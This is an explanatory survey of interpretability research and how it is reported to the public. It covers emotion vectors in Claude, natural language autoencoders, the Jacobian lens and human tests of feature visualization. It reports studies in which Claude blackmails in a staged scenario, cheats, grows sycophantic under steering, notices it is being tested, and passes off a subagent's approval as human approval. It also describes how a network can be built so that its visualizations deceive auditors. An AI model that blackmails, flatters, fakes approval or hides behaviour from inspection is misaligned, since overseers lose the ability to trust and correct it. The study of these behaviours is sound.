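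Some accounts also got the numbers wrong. The Insider's Russian news story, *Anthropic обнаружила «эмоциональные векторы» в Claude и научилась управлять ими*, explains that none of this means Claude has feelings in the human sense. But it reports that strengthening desperation raised cheating from 5% to 70%, as though 5% were Claude's normal rate. The researchers measured the 5% with the "desperate" vector suppressed. Anthropic's lay article, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), gives the 22% blackmail rate for a suite of scenarios, while the paper gives it for one.

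Internazionale's *A che serve studiare le emozioni simulate dalle ia* (2026), an Italian column, complains that headlines about Claude "feeling" emotions pollute the debate, because some readers take them literally and others respond only by objecting to the humanising of AI. The column also describes Anthropic's staff studying their own company's product as a serious problem, and calls for more research from independent institutes. It misidentifies the model as Sonnet 4.6.

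Neither CBS's written version nor Anthropic's lay article includes a survey or experiment on what its audience concluded, so it is unknown whether any of this wording changed readers' minds.

### Should anyone call a model desperate?

Anthropic argues that refusing to use such words has drawbacks. It writes that describing the model as acting "desperate" refers to a specific, measurable pattern with demonstrable effects on behaviour. Readers can also understand the word without training, whereas they wouldn't know to expect blackmail from a more cautious description such as "activity along direction v rose".

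The words have some predictive value. Sofroniew and colleagues guessed that high "desperate" and low "calm" activation would go with blackmail, and the results matched. They also asked Claude to choose between pairs of 64 activities and steered it with 35 emotion vectors while it read some of the options. They scored the choices with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Steering with "blissful" raised an activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. Under the usual Elo formula, if Claude had chosen an activity half the time, it would choose it about 77% of the time after the increase and 15% after the decrease. These tests used a steering strength of 0.5, ten times the strength in the table of blackmail rates.

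Rust defends the word on different grounds. People say that a laptop has memory without supposing that it remembers experiences, because they define memory by what it does. "Emotion" could work the same way. The Transmitter essay nevertheless concedes that another word would probably cause less confusion, if anyone could find a good one.

In *Do Chatbots Have Emotions?*, the computer-graphics researcher Glassner rejects emotion words for chatbots and calls the reasoning "a tower of one conceptual mistake built on another". He also notes that a working computer memory gives the same answer every time, while human memory is deeply fallible. That weakens Rust's analogy, since even a word that everyone accepts can suggest similarities that don't exist. Still, "memory" can do little harm because almost nobody thinks a laptop has experiences, whereas many people are unsure about chatbots.

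In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologist Gross (2026) makes a more specific objection. Gross accepts that emotions can be defined by their functions, but asks whether Claude's representations perform those functions. One is to interpret a situation in context, and the Anthropic findings partly support the idea that Claude's representations do this. The other is to reorganise a person's attention, decision speed and motivation in response. Claude's representations change its output, but Gross sees no such reorganisation. Human emotions also have variable patterns in the brain, unlike the consistent ones in Claude. On this view, calling the representations "functional emotions" overstates what they do, even without any claim that Claude has feelings.

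Emotion words can also lead to wrong predictions about Claude's behavior. Turning up "happy" reduced blackmail, but so did turning up "sad". Turning up "angry" increased blackmail up to a point, but beyond that Claude exposed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage. Turning up "calm" or "loving", which sound safe, made Claude more sycophantic. When a user claimed that their paintings predicted disasters, the unsteered model politely disagreed, but with "loving" turned up it told the user not to fear their gift.

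Training results are even easier to misread. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant increased the activity of the "gloomy" and "brooding" vectors and reduced that of "playful" and "enthusiastic". The researchers suggest that training may have moved Claude away from flattery and hostility towards a more measured tone. The headline "Anthropic made Claude gloomy" would describe the vectors fairly accurately but leave out this interpretation.

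Words like "panic" also imply a motive. People panic because they fear what will happen to them, so a viewer who hears that Claude panicked about a shutdown will naturally infer that it wanted to survive. Longreads used the language of crime, writing that Claude "broke bad" in the same kind of test. The experiments show that a representation of desperation makes blackmail more likely, but not whether Claude wants to survive or is continuing a story about a desperate assistant that does. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the model to an author writing a character, but argue that the behaviour is no less important for that, because the character sends the emails.

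The choice of words could also affect policy. Anthropic suggests monitoring these vectors for spikes in desperation or panic as an early warning, and Stanford's Luo Lab thinks the experiments support a kind of "psychiatric monitoring" of language models. An alarm based on these vectors could also go off when a user writes about an eviction, when Claude reads someone else's desperate email, or when a long task uses up its budget, but an official who takes "psychiatric monitoring" literally might expect it to go off only when the model is in distress.

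Journalists can use the emotion word without implying that Claude felt anything. A journalist could write, "In a fictional test, Claude resorted to blackmail in 72% of runs, up from 22%, when researchers strengthened a pattern linked to the idea of desperation." This is longer than "Claude panicked", but readers learn what the researchers changed and what happened next.

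## Tools that turn internal states into text: natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens

Someone has to label a feature or an emotion vector before a journalist can write about it, and the label may be wrong. In 2026, Anthropic released two methods that produce readable words without this labeling. A natural language autoencoder generates a few short paragraphs about an activation. The Jacobian lens ranks the words that an activation makes a model more likely to produce. Neuronpedia hosts versions of both for open-weight models. Readers can easily mistake the output for the model's own account of what it was thinking.

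### From an activation to a paragraph and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with three copies of one language model:

- The target model supplies the activations, and the researchers leave it unchanged.
- The verbalizer receives one activation, in the place where its prompt would normally have a word, and writes a text about it.
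- The reconstructor receives only that text and tries to recover the activation.

Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so the researchers score the round trip instead. If h is the activation, z is the text and R(z) is the reconstruction, then

error = ‖h − R(z)‖²

share explained = 1 − (average error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

Suppose the activation is (0.6, 0.8) and the reconstruction is (0.8, 0.6). The squared error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If that error is typical, and activations have an average squared distance of 0.4 from their mean, the share of variance explained is 1 − 0.08/0.4 = 0.8. The finished autoencoders in the paper reach between 0.6 and 0.8.

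During training, the verbalizer becomes more likely to write texts that lead to small errors, while the reconstructor gets better at using them. A text can score well without being true or even readable. In some early runs, the text became gibberish while the score kept improving. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each passage. They admit that this prompt "leads the witness", and it also gave the explanations their style.

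The two copies could still have developed a private code that only looks like English. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

### Reading the explanation of a couplet

The paper's web page lets readers click on a word in a transcript and see the explanation for it. One transcript repeats Anthropic's earlier rhyme experiment with Claude Opus 4.6, asking for a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Here is how parts of the explanation at the line break compare with the prompt:

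| In the explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| A playful verse about an animal | Reasonable |
| The verse will probably end with "rabbit" | The prompt can't settle this, but Opus does write "rabbit" |
| The last word so far is "rabbit" | False, it is "it" |
| Someone asked for help fixing a poem | False |
| The text includes "Wearing my white jacket" | False |

The explanation correctly identifies the rabbit as a theme but is wrong about what the text contains. It seems to describe a word that Opus is about to write as one already in the text.

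To test whether the theme mattered, the researchers edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to Opus's activation at the line break. The steering worked about half the time. Some of the failed outputs were strange, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

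Putting "mouse" into the explanation might have made the word more likely whether or not Opus had a plan. Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus for a random odd number under instructions that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered Opus with the difference, it gave odd numbers more often. This is better evidence that the explanation captured something Opus was using, though the behaviour was fragile and apparently didn't appear in the public version of the model.

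On Neuronpedia, users can try this with their own prompts on Google's Gemma 3 27B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. In an example from *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) change "cat" to "dog" in the model's reply, then ask for an explanation of the "dog" token. The explanations on the site usually have three paragraphs, two about the wider context and one about the token itself.

The explanation shows what the model may represent after reading "dog" in that position. It helps to compare it with the explanation for "cat", preferably over several attempts, because the wording varies at random. The explanation can't show why the model chose "dog", because the user chose it, so any reason in the text for the model's choice is made up.

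### How often is the text wrong?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found false claims about the input in the explanations at what they call a substantial rate, and more training didn't reduce it. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out the checkable claims in explanations of ordinary texts and judge each one. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about details. For a passage on Korean history, for instance, one explanation named a historical source that the passage never mentioned.

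A claim that recurs in the explanations of neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also tends to damage the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this effect is too noisy to show whether any individual claim is true.

All of these checks concern the text the model was reading. Claims about what the model was thinking are harder to check and the most likely to make news. Researchers can sometimes find outside evidence for them. An early version of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in Russian, and the explanations kept referring to a Russian-speaking user well before the reply began. These references led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language.

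An explanation can also leave out something important. In Anthropic's blackmail test, Opus sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but the explanations of the words right next to that statement didn't mention the suspicion.

This affects one of the most quotable results. In the article for general readers, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company writes that the method indicates Claude is aware of being evaluated on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. To get such figures, the researchers generated explanations for 50 random tokens in each response and counted the response if a grader flagged any of them. If each explanation had an independent 0.5% chance of a false flag, the method would flag

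1 − 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 22%

of responses even if Claude never suspected anything. The true rate of false flags is probably much lower, since the method flagged under 1% of ordinary conversations on claude.ai. But the calculation shows how much the percentage depends on the number of tokens. The paper recommends using these figures only for comparisons, and warns that 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time.

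The grader also counted the phrase "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness. A model could recognise a familiar type of problem without suspecting that anyone is testing its behaviour.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for concepts that a model is ready to talk about, even if it isn't about to mention them. For each layer ℓ, they calculate

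J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and h(final, t′) is the residual stream at the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how much the final residual stream changes when the earlier one changes slightly. Averaging over many pairs of tokens in 1,000 short texts removes effects specific to one text and leaves one matrix per layer that describes the model's general tendencies.

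To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's normal last step:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) · h))

W contains a direction for every token in the vocabulary, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Suppose activations have two numbers and the later layers, on average, swap them, so the activation (3, 1) becomes (1, 3). If the direction for "spider" is (0, 1) and the direction for "ant" is (1, 0), "spider" scores 3 and "ant" scores 1. With only these two words and no rescaling, the lens gives "spider" a probability of 88%. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J, which does the swapping here, so it ranks "ant" first.

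The Jacobian lens gives each vocabulary token a direction at each layer. The J-space contains every activation that is a sum of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations.

### Counting to five

In one example in the paper's interactive viewer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 receives the prompt "Count to five and introspect deeply" and counts to five. The viewer shows the prompt above a grid with a column for each token and a row for each layer, and each cell contains the top word from the lens. Readers can pin words to see how their rank changes.

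In the layers near the end of the model, the top words are the ones Claude is about to write. In the layers before those, "halfway" and "done" appear as the count progresses, although neither word is in the prompt or the reply. "Thoughts", "AI" and "consciousness" also rank highly.

Readers can infer that Claude's activations track its progress and contain concepts related to introspection while it writes only numbers. But the prompt told Claude to introspect, so the presence of those concepts doesn't show that it did, let alone that it is conscious. In a related test, Gurnee and colleagues found that just mentioning a concept could activate it almost as strongly as asking the model to focus on it. Someone using an open-weight model on Neuronpedia could delete "and introspect deeply" from the prompt and see which words disappear.

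The grid can also look more meaningful than it is, because a ranking always has a top word, even when the activation contains nothing the lens can decode. In roughly the first third of the layers, the words are mostly noise. The lens has no single entry for a concept that takes more than one token, such as "prompt injection". Neuronpedia introduced its Jacobian lens in July 2026 and announced an improved version in October.

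### Why the researchers call it a workspace

Global workspace theory describes the brain as many specialised processors that work in parallel, mostly outside awareness. It holds that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a small shared workspace that broadcasts it to those processors.

The researchers built the lens from directions that affect the model's words, so it isn't surprising that replacing "Soccer" with "Rugby" in the J-space changes the sport Claude says it was thinking of. A better test uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens shows "spider" before Claude answers "8", and when the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", Claude answered "6". Swaps like this worked on 70% of 50 prompts.

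To compare the J-space with the rest of the activation, they measured Claude's representations of various concepts without using the lens, then split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part brought the new concept into Claude's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the outside part, even though the inside part contained only 6–7% of the variance.

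Other experiments looked for the structure that the theory predicts:

| Prediction | Test on the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early processing happens outside the workspace | Compare the lens's output across layers | Meaningful words appear from about 38% to 92% of the way through |
| The workspace holds little at once | Have the model read a list of 80 unrelated words | About six of the words already read are present at any point |
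| One interpretation wins abruptly | Blend the inputs for two countries in varying proportions | Early layers reflect the blend, while later ones switch sharply between the countries |
| Many processors receive the contents | Measure how strongly the next layer's MLP amplifies each direction | Up to about ten times as strongly as a random direction |

The J-space can hold more words at once when the words are related. After reading only "shark", the model already had "whale" and "ocean" in its J-space, so a word's presence there doesn't show that the model has read it.

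Some of the amplification in the last row may result from how the directions were chosen, since a direction that later layers ignored would have little effect on the output. Gurnee and colleagues got more direct evidence by switching off the 1% of attention heads that best pass J-space directions from one token to another. Claude's rate of correctly reporting a concept the researchers had injected fell from 54% to 9%, while its top choice for the next word changed at only 5% of positions. Switching off the same number of random heads didn't reduce the reporting rate.

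The resemblance to the brain has limits. In the theory, signals circulate through loops that keep information available, but a language model has no such loops within a single run. The researchers didn't show that the rest of the model consists of separate specialised processors. They also don't know whether the early layers lack a workspace or the lens can't read them.

### The same word in different situations

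The Jacobian lens lists concepts without showing how they relate to each other. Three of the paper's safety tests make this a practical problem, because "fake" appears in all of them:

| What was happening | Words from the lens | The researchers' interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude read the emails in the staged blackmail scenario | "fake", "fictional" | Claude recognised that the scenario was artificial |
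| Claude read invented search results | "fake", "fraud" | Claude recognised an attempt to manipulate it |
| Claude had a subagent approve its own action, then treated this as human approval | "fake", "fraud" | A sign of deceptive or improper intent |

Each interpretation is plausible, but it relies on the transcript as well as the list of words. Someone with only the list couldn't tell whether Claude was noticing a deception or committing one.

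The researchers tested the first interpretation by removing "fake", "fictional" and related words from the J-space. In 3% of runs, Claude then said that it was in a test, down from 71%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. This is good evidence that the words represented suspicion of a test and that the suspicion affected Claude's behaviour. In most of the altered runs, Claude still refused on ethical grounds.

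A list with no suspicious words also doesn't prove that a model is safe. Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude can perform practised tasks without using the J-space. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, Claude named the language of a Spanish passage as French but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A model with enough practice at a harmful behaviour might also be able to carry it out without using the J-space.

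### Whose words are they?

Anthropic subtitled its article on natural language autoencoders "Turning Claude's thoughts into text" and wrote that the method "does speak for itself—literally". One of the article's examples, an explanation from the blackmail test, reads, "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The verbalizer wrote this explanation, though the first person makes it look like a private confession by Claude. The verbalizer had been trained on another model's guesses about what language models think.

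Researchers have reasons to trust the verbalizer more than an answer from Claude itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that Claude, if asked afterwards whether it had suspected a test, could reread the whole conversation and work out a plausible answer, or it could lie. The verbalizer sees only one activation, so it has less to guess from. Its training also rewards it for conveying what the activation contains, whether or not Claude would have admitted it.

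A natural language autoencoder's verbalizer is a large language model, so it could infer more than the activation contains. Researchers can't tell which part of an activation led to which sentence. The model may also be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour. The Jacobian lens multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix, which leaves much less room for invention, but people have to interpret how the resulting words are connected.

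The blogger Dubach (2026) accepted that natural language autoencoders work but objected that Anthropic's press release "skips three structural problems". Anthropic's article does warn that explanations can be wrong, including about the model's reasoning, and advises readers to look for themes and seek other evidence. But it doesn't mention the leading prompt used to generate the first training examples, the risk that the verbalizer infers too much, or the warning against taking the awareness percentages literally.

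For an auditor, the text is most useful as a source of leads. Anthropic had AI agents look for the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model without access to its training data. The agents succeeded less than 3% of the time without the new method, and still only 12% to 15% of the time with it.

### The claim about consciousness

Philosophers distinguish between access consciousness, which means being able to report information and reason with it, and phenomenal consciousness, which means having experiences. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) claims to present evidence about access consciousness. It says that the experiments don't show that Claude has experiences, and that perhaps no experiment could settle whether it does.

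When Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest J-space directions while Claude described its own stream of consciousness, the writing stayed fluent but became detached and mechanical. The same thing happened when Claude described a person waiting by the phone for bad news. The J-space therefore seems to help Claude write about experience in general, and the change is no evidence that Claude lost any experience of its own.

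The article is careful in what it says about experience but less careful about how reliably the interventions work. To show that one representation can serve many purposes, Anthropic describes replacing "France" with "China", after which Claude gave China's capital, language, continent and currency. The article doesn't mention that in the full experiment, which also covered animals, months and numbers, such swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength.

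Anthropic also writes that its findings make it possible to distinguish Claude's deliberate decisions from its automatic ones. In the experiments, "deliberate" roughly means that the task depends on the J-space, but a lawyer or regulator could easily take it to mean that Claude intended the result and should have known better. According to the paper, nobody can yet predict which tasks will use the J-space.

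Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the paper, including Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of the theory. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) is based on several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey, who co-wrote the paper. The paper was still changing during those discussions, partly in response to Dehaene and Naccache's questions, so their role was closer to peer review than to commentary after the fact. Neel Nanda, who leads a language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

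Accounts for wider audiences differed in how they discussed consciousness. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) kept close to the paper, describing something "functionally like" the brain's workspace. *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, says the work doesn't show that Claude has subjective experiences, or that it lacks them. The lawyers Forrest and Caravello suggested a stronger idea in the title of their law firm's podcast, *Finding a Precondition for Consciousness?* A precondition is something that consciousness requires, but Gurnee and colleagues say that a workspace may be neither necessary nor sufficient for experience. Even with the question mark, someone who sees only the title may think that Claude is one step closer to being conscious.

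Anthropic's two articles and Lin and Chanin's post do not include a test of what readers or users understood. Such a test could show people the words "fake" and "fraud" without the transcript, ask what Claude was doing, and treat a confident answer as a sign that they misunderstood the tool.

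## Do pictures of features help people predict what a network does?

Researchers have tested displays of image networks on people more directly than most displays of language models. An image network sorts photographs into categories such as "zebra" or "ambulance", and its units respond to patterns such as stripes, fur or wheels. Feature visualization produces a picture of what a unit responds to. Since 2020, several experiments have tested whether people who see these pictures can predict what the unit will do.

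### How to draw what a unit responds to

Feature visualization usually starts with random noise and changes the pixels a little at a time to make one unit as active as possible. It looks for

x* = the image x that maximises a(x)

where a(x) is the unit's activation on image x. At each step, a program calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the activation, then changes all the pixels in the direction that raises it.

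Take an invented unit that looks at only two pixels, each with a value between 0 (black) and 1 (white):

a(x) = 0.9·x₁ + 0.1·x₂

A step of size 0.5 from mid-grey, (0.5, 0.5), leads to (0.95, 0.55) and raises the activation from 0.5 to 0.91. After ten steps both pixels are white and the activation is at its maximum. The finished picture doesn't show that the first pixel matters nine times as much as the second.

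On a real network, this basic procedure gives noisy images, so researchers add rules that favour smoother or more natural-looking ones. The rules make the pictures easier to recognise, but part of what a viewer sees then comes from the researchers' choices.

The pictures reached a wider audience through Distill, an online journal known for its interactive figures. In 2017 it published *Feature Visualization*, by Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert, and its later articles on circuits also relied on the method. In 2020, OpenAI opened Microscope, a website where anyone could browse such pictures for the units of several well-known image networks. It was roughly equivalent to Neuronpedia, but with pictures instead of labels. A visitor who saw a picture full of dog snouts would naturally conclude that the unit detected dog snouts.

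### Which photograph activates the unit?

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, turned that kind of conclusion into a prediction test. (A CNN, or convolutional neural network, is a common type of image network.) A typical trial went like this:

1. The participant saw nine images that activated a unit strongly on one side of the screen, and nine that activated it very little on the other. The images were either all synthetic or all photographs.
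2. Two new photographs appeared in the middle. One activated the unit strongly and the other did not.
3. The participant chose one, and rated their confidence from 1 to 3.
4. The program showed the correct answer.

For example, if the nine strongly activating images were full of stripes, a zebra would be a better choice than a teapot. The units came from throughout GoogLeNet, an older image network also called Inception V1. Ten people took part in the first experiment and 23 in the second.

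| Examples shown | Correct with synthetic images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, nine strong and nine weak | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| Second experiment, nine strong and nine weak | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
| Second experiment, one strong | 65 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |

Guessing would give 50%, and participants in the first experiment who saw no examples scored close to that, so the synthetic pictures helped. The researchers had included photographs only as a simple baseline and were surprised that these helped more. With photographs, participants were also more confident and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster.

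The test images were photographs, which may have given photographs an unfair advantage over synthetic images. Borowski and colleagues argued that people mainly want to know how a network handles natural images. Supporters of synthetic images had also claimed that these show more precisely what a unit responds to because they don't have to look natural.

Some of the results were encouraging for public displays. People who knew about image networks did no better than lay participants, though the sample of 23 was small. Units chosen for their clear pictures were only slightly easier than random ones, and the difference wasn't significant. The pictures in Distill articles are therefore less likely to have given a badly distorted impression of the other units.

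The synthetic images improved participants' predictions, but participants' opinions of the images were a poor guide to how much they helped. On average, people rated the images as neither intuitive nor unintuitive, and after the experiment their ratings had risen significantly for only one of the three units. A few found the images exhausting to interpret.

A high score doesn't show how a participant reached the answer. The researchers wrote that they were often surprised when people chose the right photograph, and couldn't tell how the participants had done it. They had also made the test as easy as they could by taking the two photographs from opposite extremes of the unit's activations.

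### Covering part of the photograph

People can pass this first test by matching colours or textures without knowing which part of a photograph activates the unit. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues therefore asked people to predict how covering part of the photograph would affect the unit's activation (*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, 2021).

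Suppose a photograph of a dog on a lawn activates a unit at 10. The participant sees this photograph, nine reference images for the unit, and two copies of the photograph with a square covering a different spot in each. One square hides the dog's head and lowers the activation to 2, while the other hides some grass and lowers it only to 9. The participant has to choose the copy that activates the unit more strongly. Someone who has worked out from the reference images that the unit responds to dogs' heads will choose the copy with the grass covered.

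The numbers in this example are invented, but the procedure is real. For each photograph, the researchers found the positions of the square that left the activation highest and lowest. They avoided technical terms in the instructions and told participants to choose the image "more favored" by a machine.

Synthetic images should make it easier than photographs do to tell what a unit responds to. Photographs of dogs usually show the eyes and the face together, so they can't show which of the two a unit responds to, whereas a synthetic image might show only eyes.

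The 323 participants were recruited online, and each saw only one kind of reference image. Two of the researchers also took the test as experts. Online participants were right 68 ± 4% of the time with synthetic images (67% according to the paper's results section) and 60 ± 3% of the time without any reference images. They were right 66–67% of the time with photographs, with a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, and with photographs blurred everywhere except one important patch. The two experts did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the online participants.

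People who saw reference images scored 68%, which is 18 points better than guessing but only 8 points better than the group that saw none. People can often guess that a network responds to the main object in a photograph. Always choosing the copy in which that object is more visible gives about 63% without any reference images, as does always choosing the copy in which the square hides the plainer patch, such as blue sky.

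Participants did well on one unit that seemed to respond to yellow and black, but on most units they were close to chance or just above it. The squares were all the same size, so they couldn't always cover exactly what the unit responded to. The experiment gives no evidence that people learn what causes a unit to respond better from synthetic pictures than from ordinary photographs, but it doesn't rule out that they can learn this from pictures.

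### Larger networks and harder questions

The early experiments used one old network. Larger networks might be easier to interpret because they have more units, so each unit is less likely to respond to several unrelated things. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this by repeating Borowski's task on nine networks with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters. Some had been trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, but only 76,000 passed all the quality checks.

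People scored about 80% on all nine networks when the examples were photographs. No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs were somewhat harder. Synthetic images again helped less than photographs.

The researchers then made the questions slightly harder for two of the networks by replacing the photographs that activated a unit most and least with less extreme ones, starting at the 99th percentile. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit strongly, since only about 10,000 in a million activate it at least as much. But accuracy fell close to chance with synthetic images and dropped sharply with photographs, and units that had been easy with extreme photographs didn't always stay easy.

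People who study any display built from extreme examples may learn to recognise the clearest cases and little else. Such displays include Neuronpedia's pages, which show the texts that activate a feature most.

Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes individual units are the right thing to look at. A poor score for single units doesn't mean people would do equally badly with the features a sparse autoencoder finds.

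### When the pictures mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked when feature visualization is guaranteed to help people predict a unit's activation. Their proof gives the viewer the images with the highest and lowest activations, and the activations themselves. This is still far too little information, as the earlier two-pixel unit shows when we compare it with another one:

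| Image | Unit 1: 0.9·x₁ + 0.1·x₂ | Unit 2: 0.1·x₁ + 0.9·x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the lowest for both | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1), the highest for both | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The two units have identical visualizations but respond to the last image in nearly opposite ways. A viewer can't tell from the visualizations alone whether the activation will be near the top or bottom of the range.

Anyone can limit the largest possible error to half the range by always predicting the midpoint, which here is 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues proved that for neural networks in general, no way of interpreting the visualizations can guarantee anything better:

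largest error ≥ (highest activation − lowest activation) / 2

No matter how someone interprets the pictures, their predictions will be at least this far off for some network with the same pictures. But the proof concerns the worst case. Borowski's participants did much better than chance on a real network, so the pictures can be useful even though they don't guarantee accurate predictions.

The worst case matters more if someone has a reason to create it. The researchers showed that a developer could make a unit respond to feathers in photographs while its visualization showed a donut. They added a small classifier E that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image produced during feature visualization. In simplified form, the rest of the circuit is

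B = max(0, donut − k·E)

C = max(0, feather − k·(1 − E))

A = B + C

Here "donut" and "feather" are the activations of two existing units, A is the deceptive unit's activation, and k is a large number, such as 100. For a photograph with a feather activation of 8 and a donut activation of 0, E is 1, so B is 0, C is 8 and A is 8. During feature visualization, E is 0, so C is 0 and A equals the donut activation. The program then draws a donut, because a donut raises A.

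Altering GoogLeNet to change the visualization of every unit in its last layer reduced its accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A small change to the method could make the visualizations show any chosen pattern, including the Mona Lisa. A second method made all 512 units in a layer of another network produce nearly the same picture without changing that network's accuracy.

The researchers say such deception may rarely be plausible in practice. But a regulator inspecting a company's model can't assume the company had no reason to hide anything. The researchers conclude that feature visualization isn't reliable for auditing a model that someone else trained.

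They also tested an unmodified GoogLeNet. They made visualizations for its categories, ran them through the network and compared the activations with those from photographs. They scored similarity on a scale where 0 is the similarity between photographs from different categories, such as a cat and an airplane, and 1 is the similarity between photographs from the same category, such as two cats. The visualizations scored about 0 for roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and the score rose only in the last third.

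The researchers conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images. The result is good evidence that the network processes a synthetic cat differently from a photographed one, even though both activate the "cat" unit. But a synthetic picture can still tell people something about what activates a unit, so this result doesn't contradict the better-than-chance scores in the prediction tests.

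### What defenders of the pictures can say

Supporters of feature visualization have acknowledged that the pictures are not enough on their own. Geirhos and colleagues quote the 2017 Distill article as saying that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". They also report that Olah and his co-authors later recommended combining it with other methods, including photographs that activate the unit. But in the occlusion test, people who saw both synthetic images and photographs did no better than people who saw only one kind.

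Another possible defence is that the pictures are for forming hypotheses. Olah and colleagues, for example, also checked their account of curve detectors against the network's weights. Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualization for exploration but not for confirming a theory. But a visitor to Microscope could easily take a picture as the final answer.

The problem could also lie in the particular method used to make the pictures. For a unit inside the network, *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) starts with parts of photographs that activate the unit strongly and records the activations these parts produce in other layers. It then adjusts a synthetic image until the activations it produces have a similar distribution, instead of searching for the image with the highest activation. It gives less weight to anything irrelevant to the unit, such as the grass behind an animal.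 The resulting pictures have fewer of the repeated patterns that make older visualizations hard to recognise.

In a study with 58 volunteers, VITAL's pictures got higher ratings than those from other methods. People's own descriptions of VITAL's pictures also came closer to the correct category. The descriptions are more convincing evidence than the ratings, because one of the rating tasks favoured VITAL. In that task, volunteers rated how well each picture reflected photographs that activate the unit, and VITAL uses such photographs as its target.

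Görgün and colleagues also ran a prediction test with 42 people, based on the 2021 occlusion study. It covered nine units inside a network called ResNet50 and four units for whole categories:

| Method | Correct, units inside the network | Correct, category units |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 95.24% | 100% |
| DeepInversion | Not applicable | 100% |
| MACO | 88.89% | 92.86% |
| Fourier | 87.30% | 90.48% |

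If each person answered three questions per method about the inner units, VITAL's score corresponds to 120 correct answers out of 126, compared with 112 for MACO and 110 for Fourier. This lead is encouraging but amounts to only eight to ten answers about nine units.

The Fourier method comes from the 2017 Distill article. In the 2021 study, people who saw pictures made with that article's approach were right only 67–68% of the time. The new test was probably much easier, perhaps because of the network, the units or the participants. The researchers report no results for people who saw ordinary photographs or no examples, so the test can't show how much participants learned from VITAL's pictures, or whether photographs would have worked just as well.

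### The same test with language models

A text version of Borowski's task would show people a feature label and ask which of two texts activates the feature. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a related test that used a language model instead of people. The model read a label and wrote texts to match it, and the researchers checked whether the texts activated the feature. Labels from their new method did better than Neuronpedia's default labels on all three models they studied. In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, for example, the new labels scored 46.13 and Neuronpedia's scored 21.03. This suggests that the new labels are more accurate, but the test didn't measure whether people can use them to predict when a feature activates.

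The same paper shows how a label can lead someone to the wrong prediction. Neuronpedia labeled one feature in Gemma-2-9B as responding to coding syntax and elements related to web development, while the new method labeled it as responding to the Dart programming language and some of its components. The language model's text about Dart activated the feature at 135.54. Its text about HTML, which was based on Neuronpedia's label, didn't activate the feature at all, although anyone who trusted that label would have expected it to.

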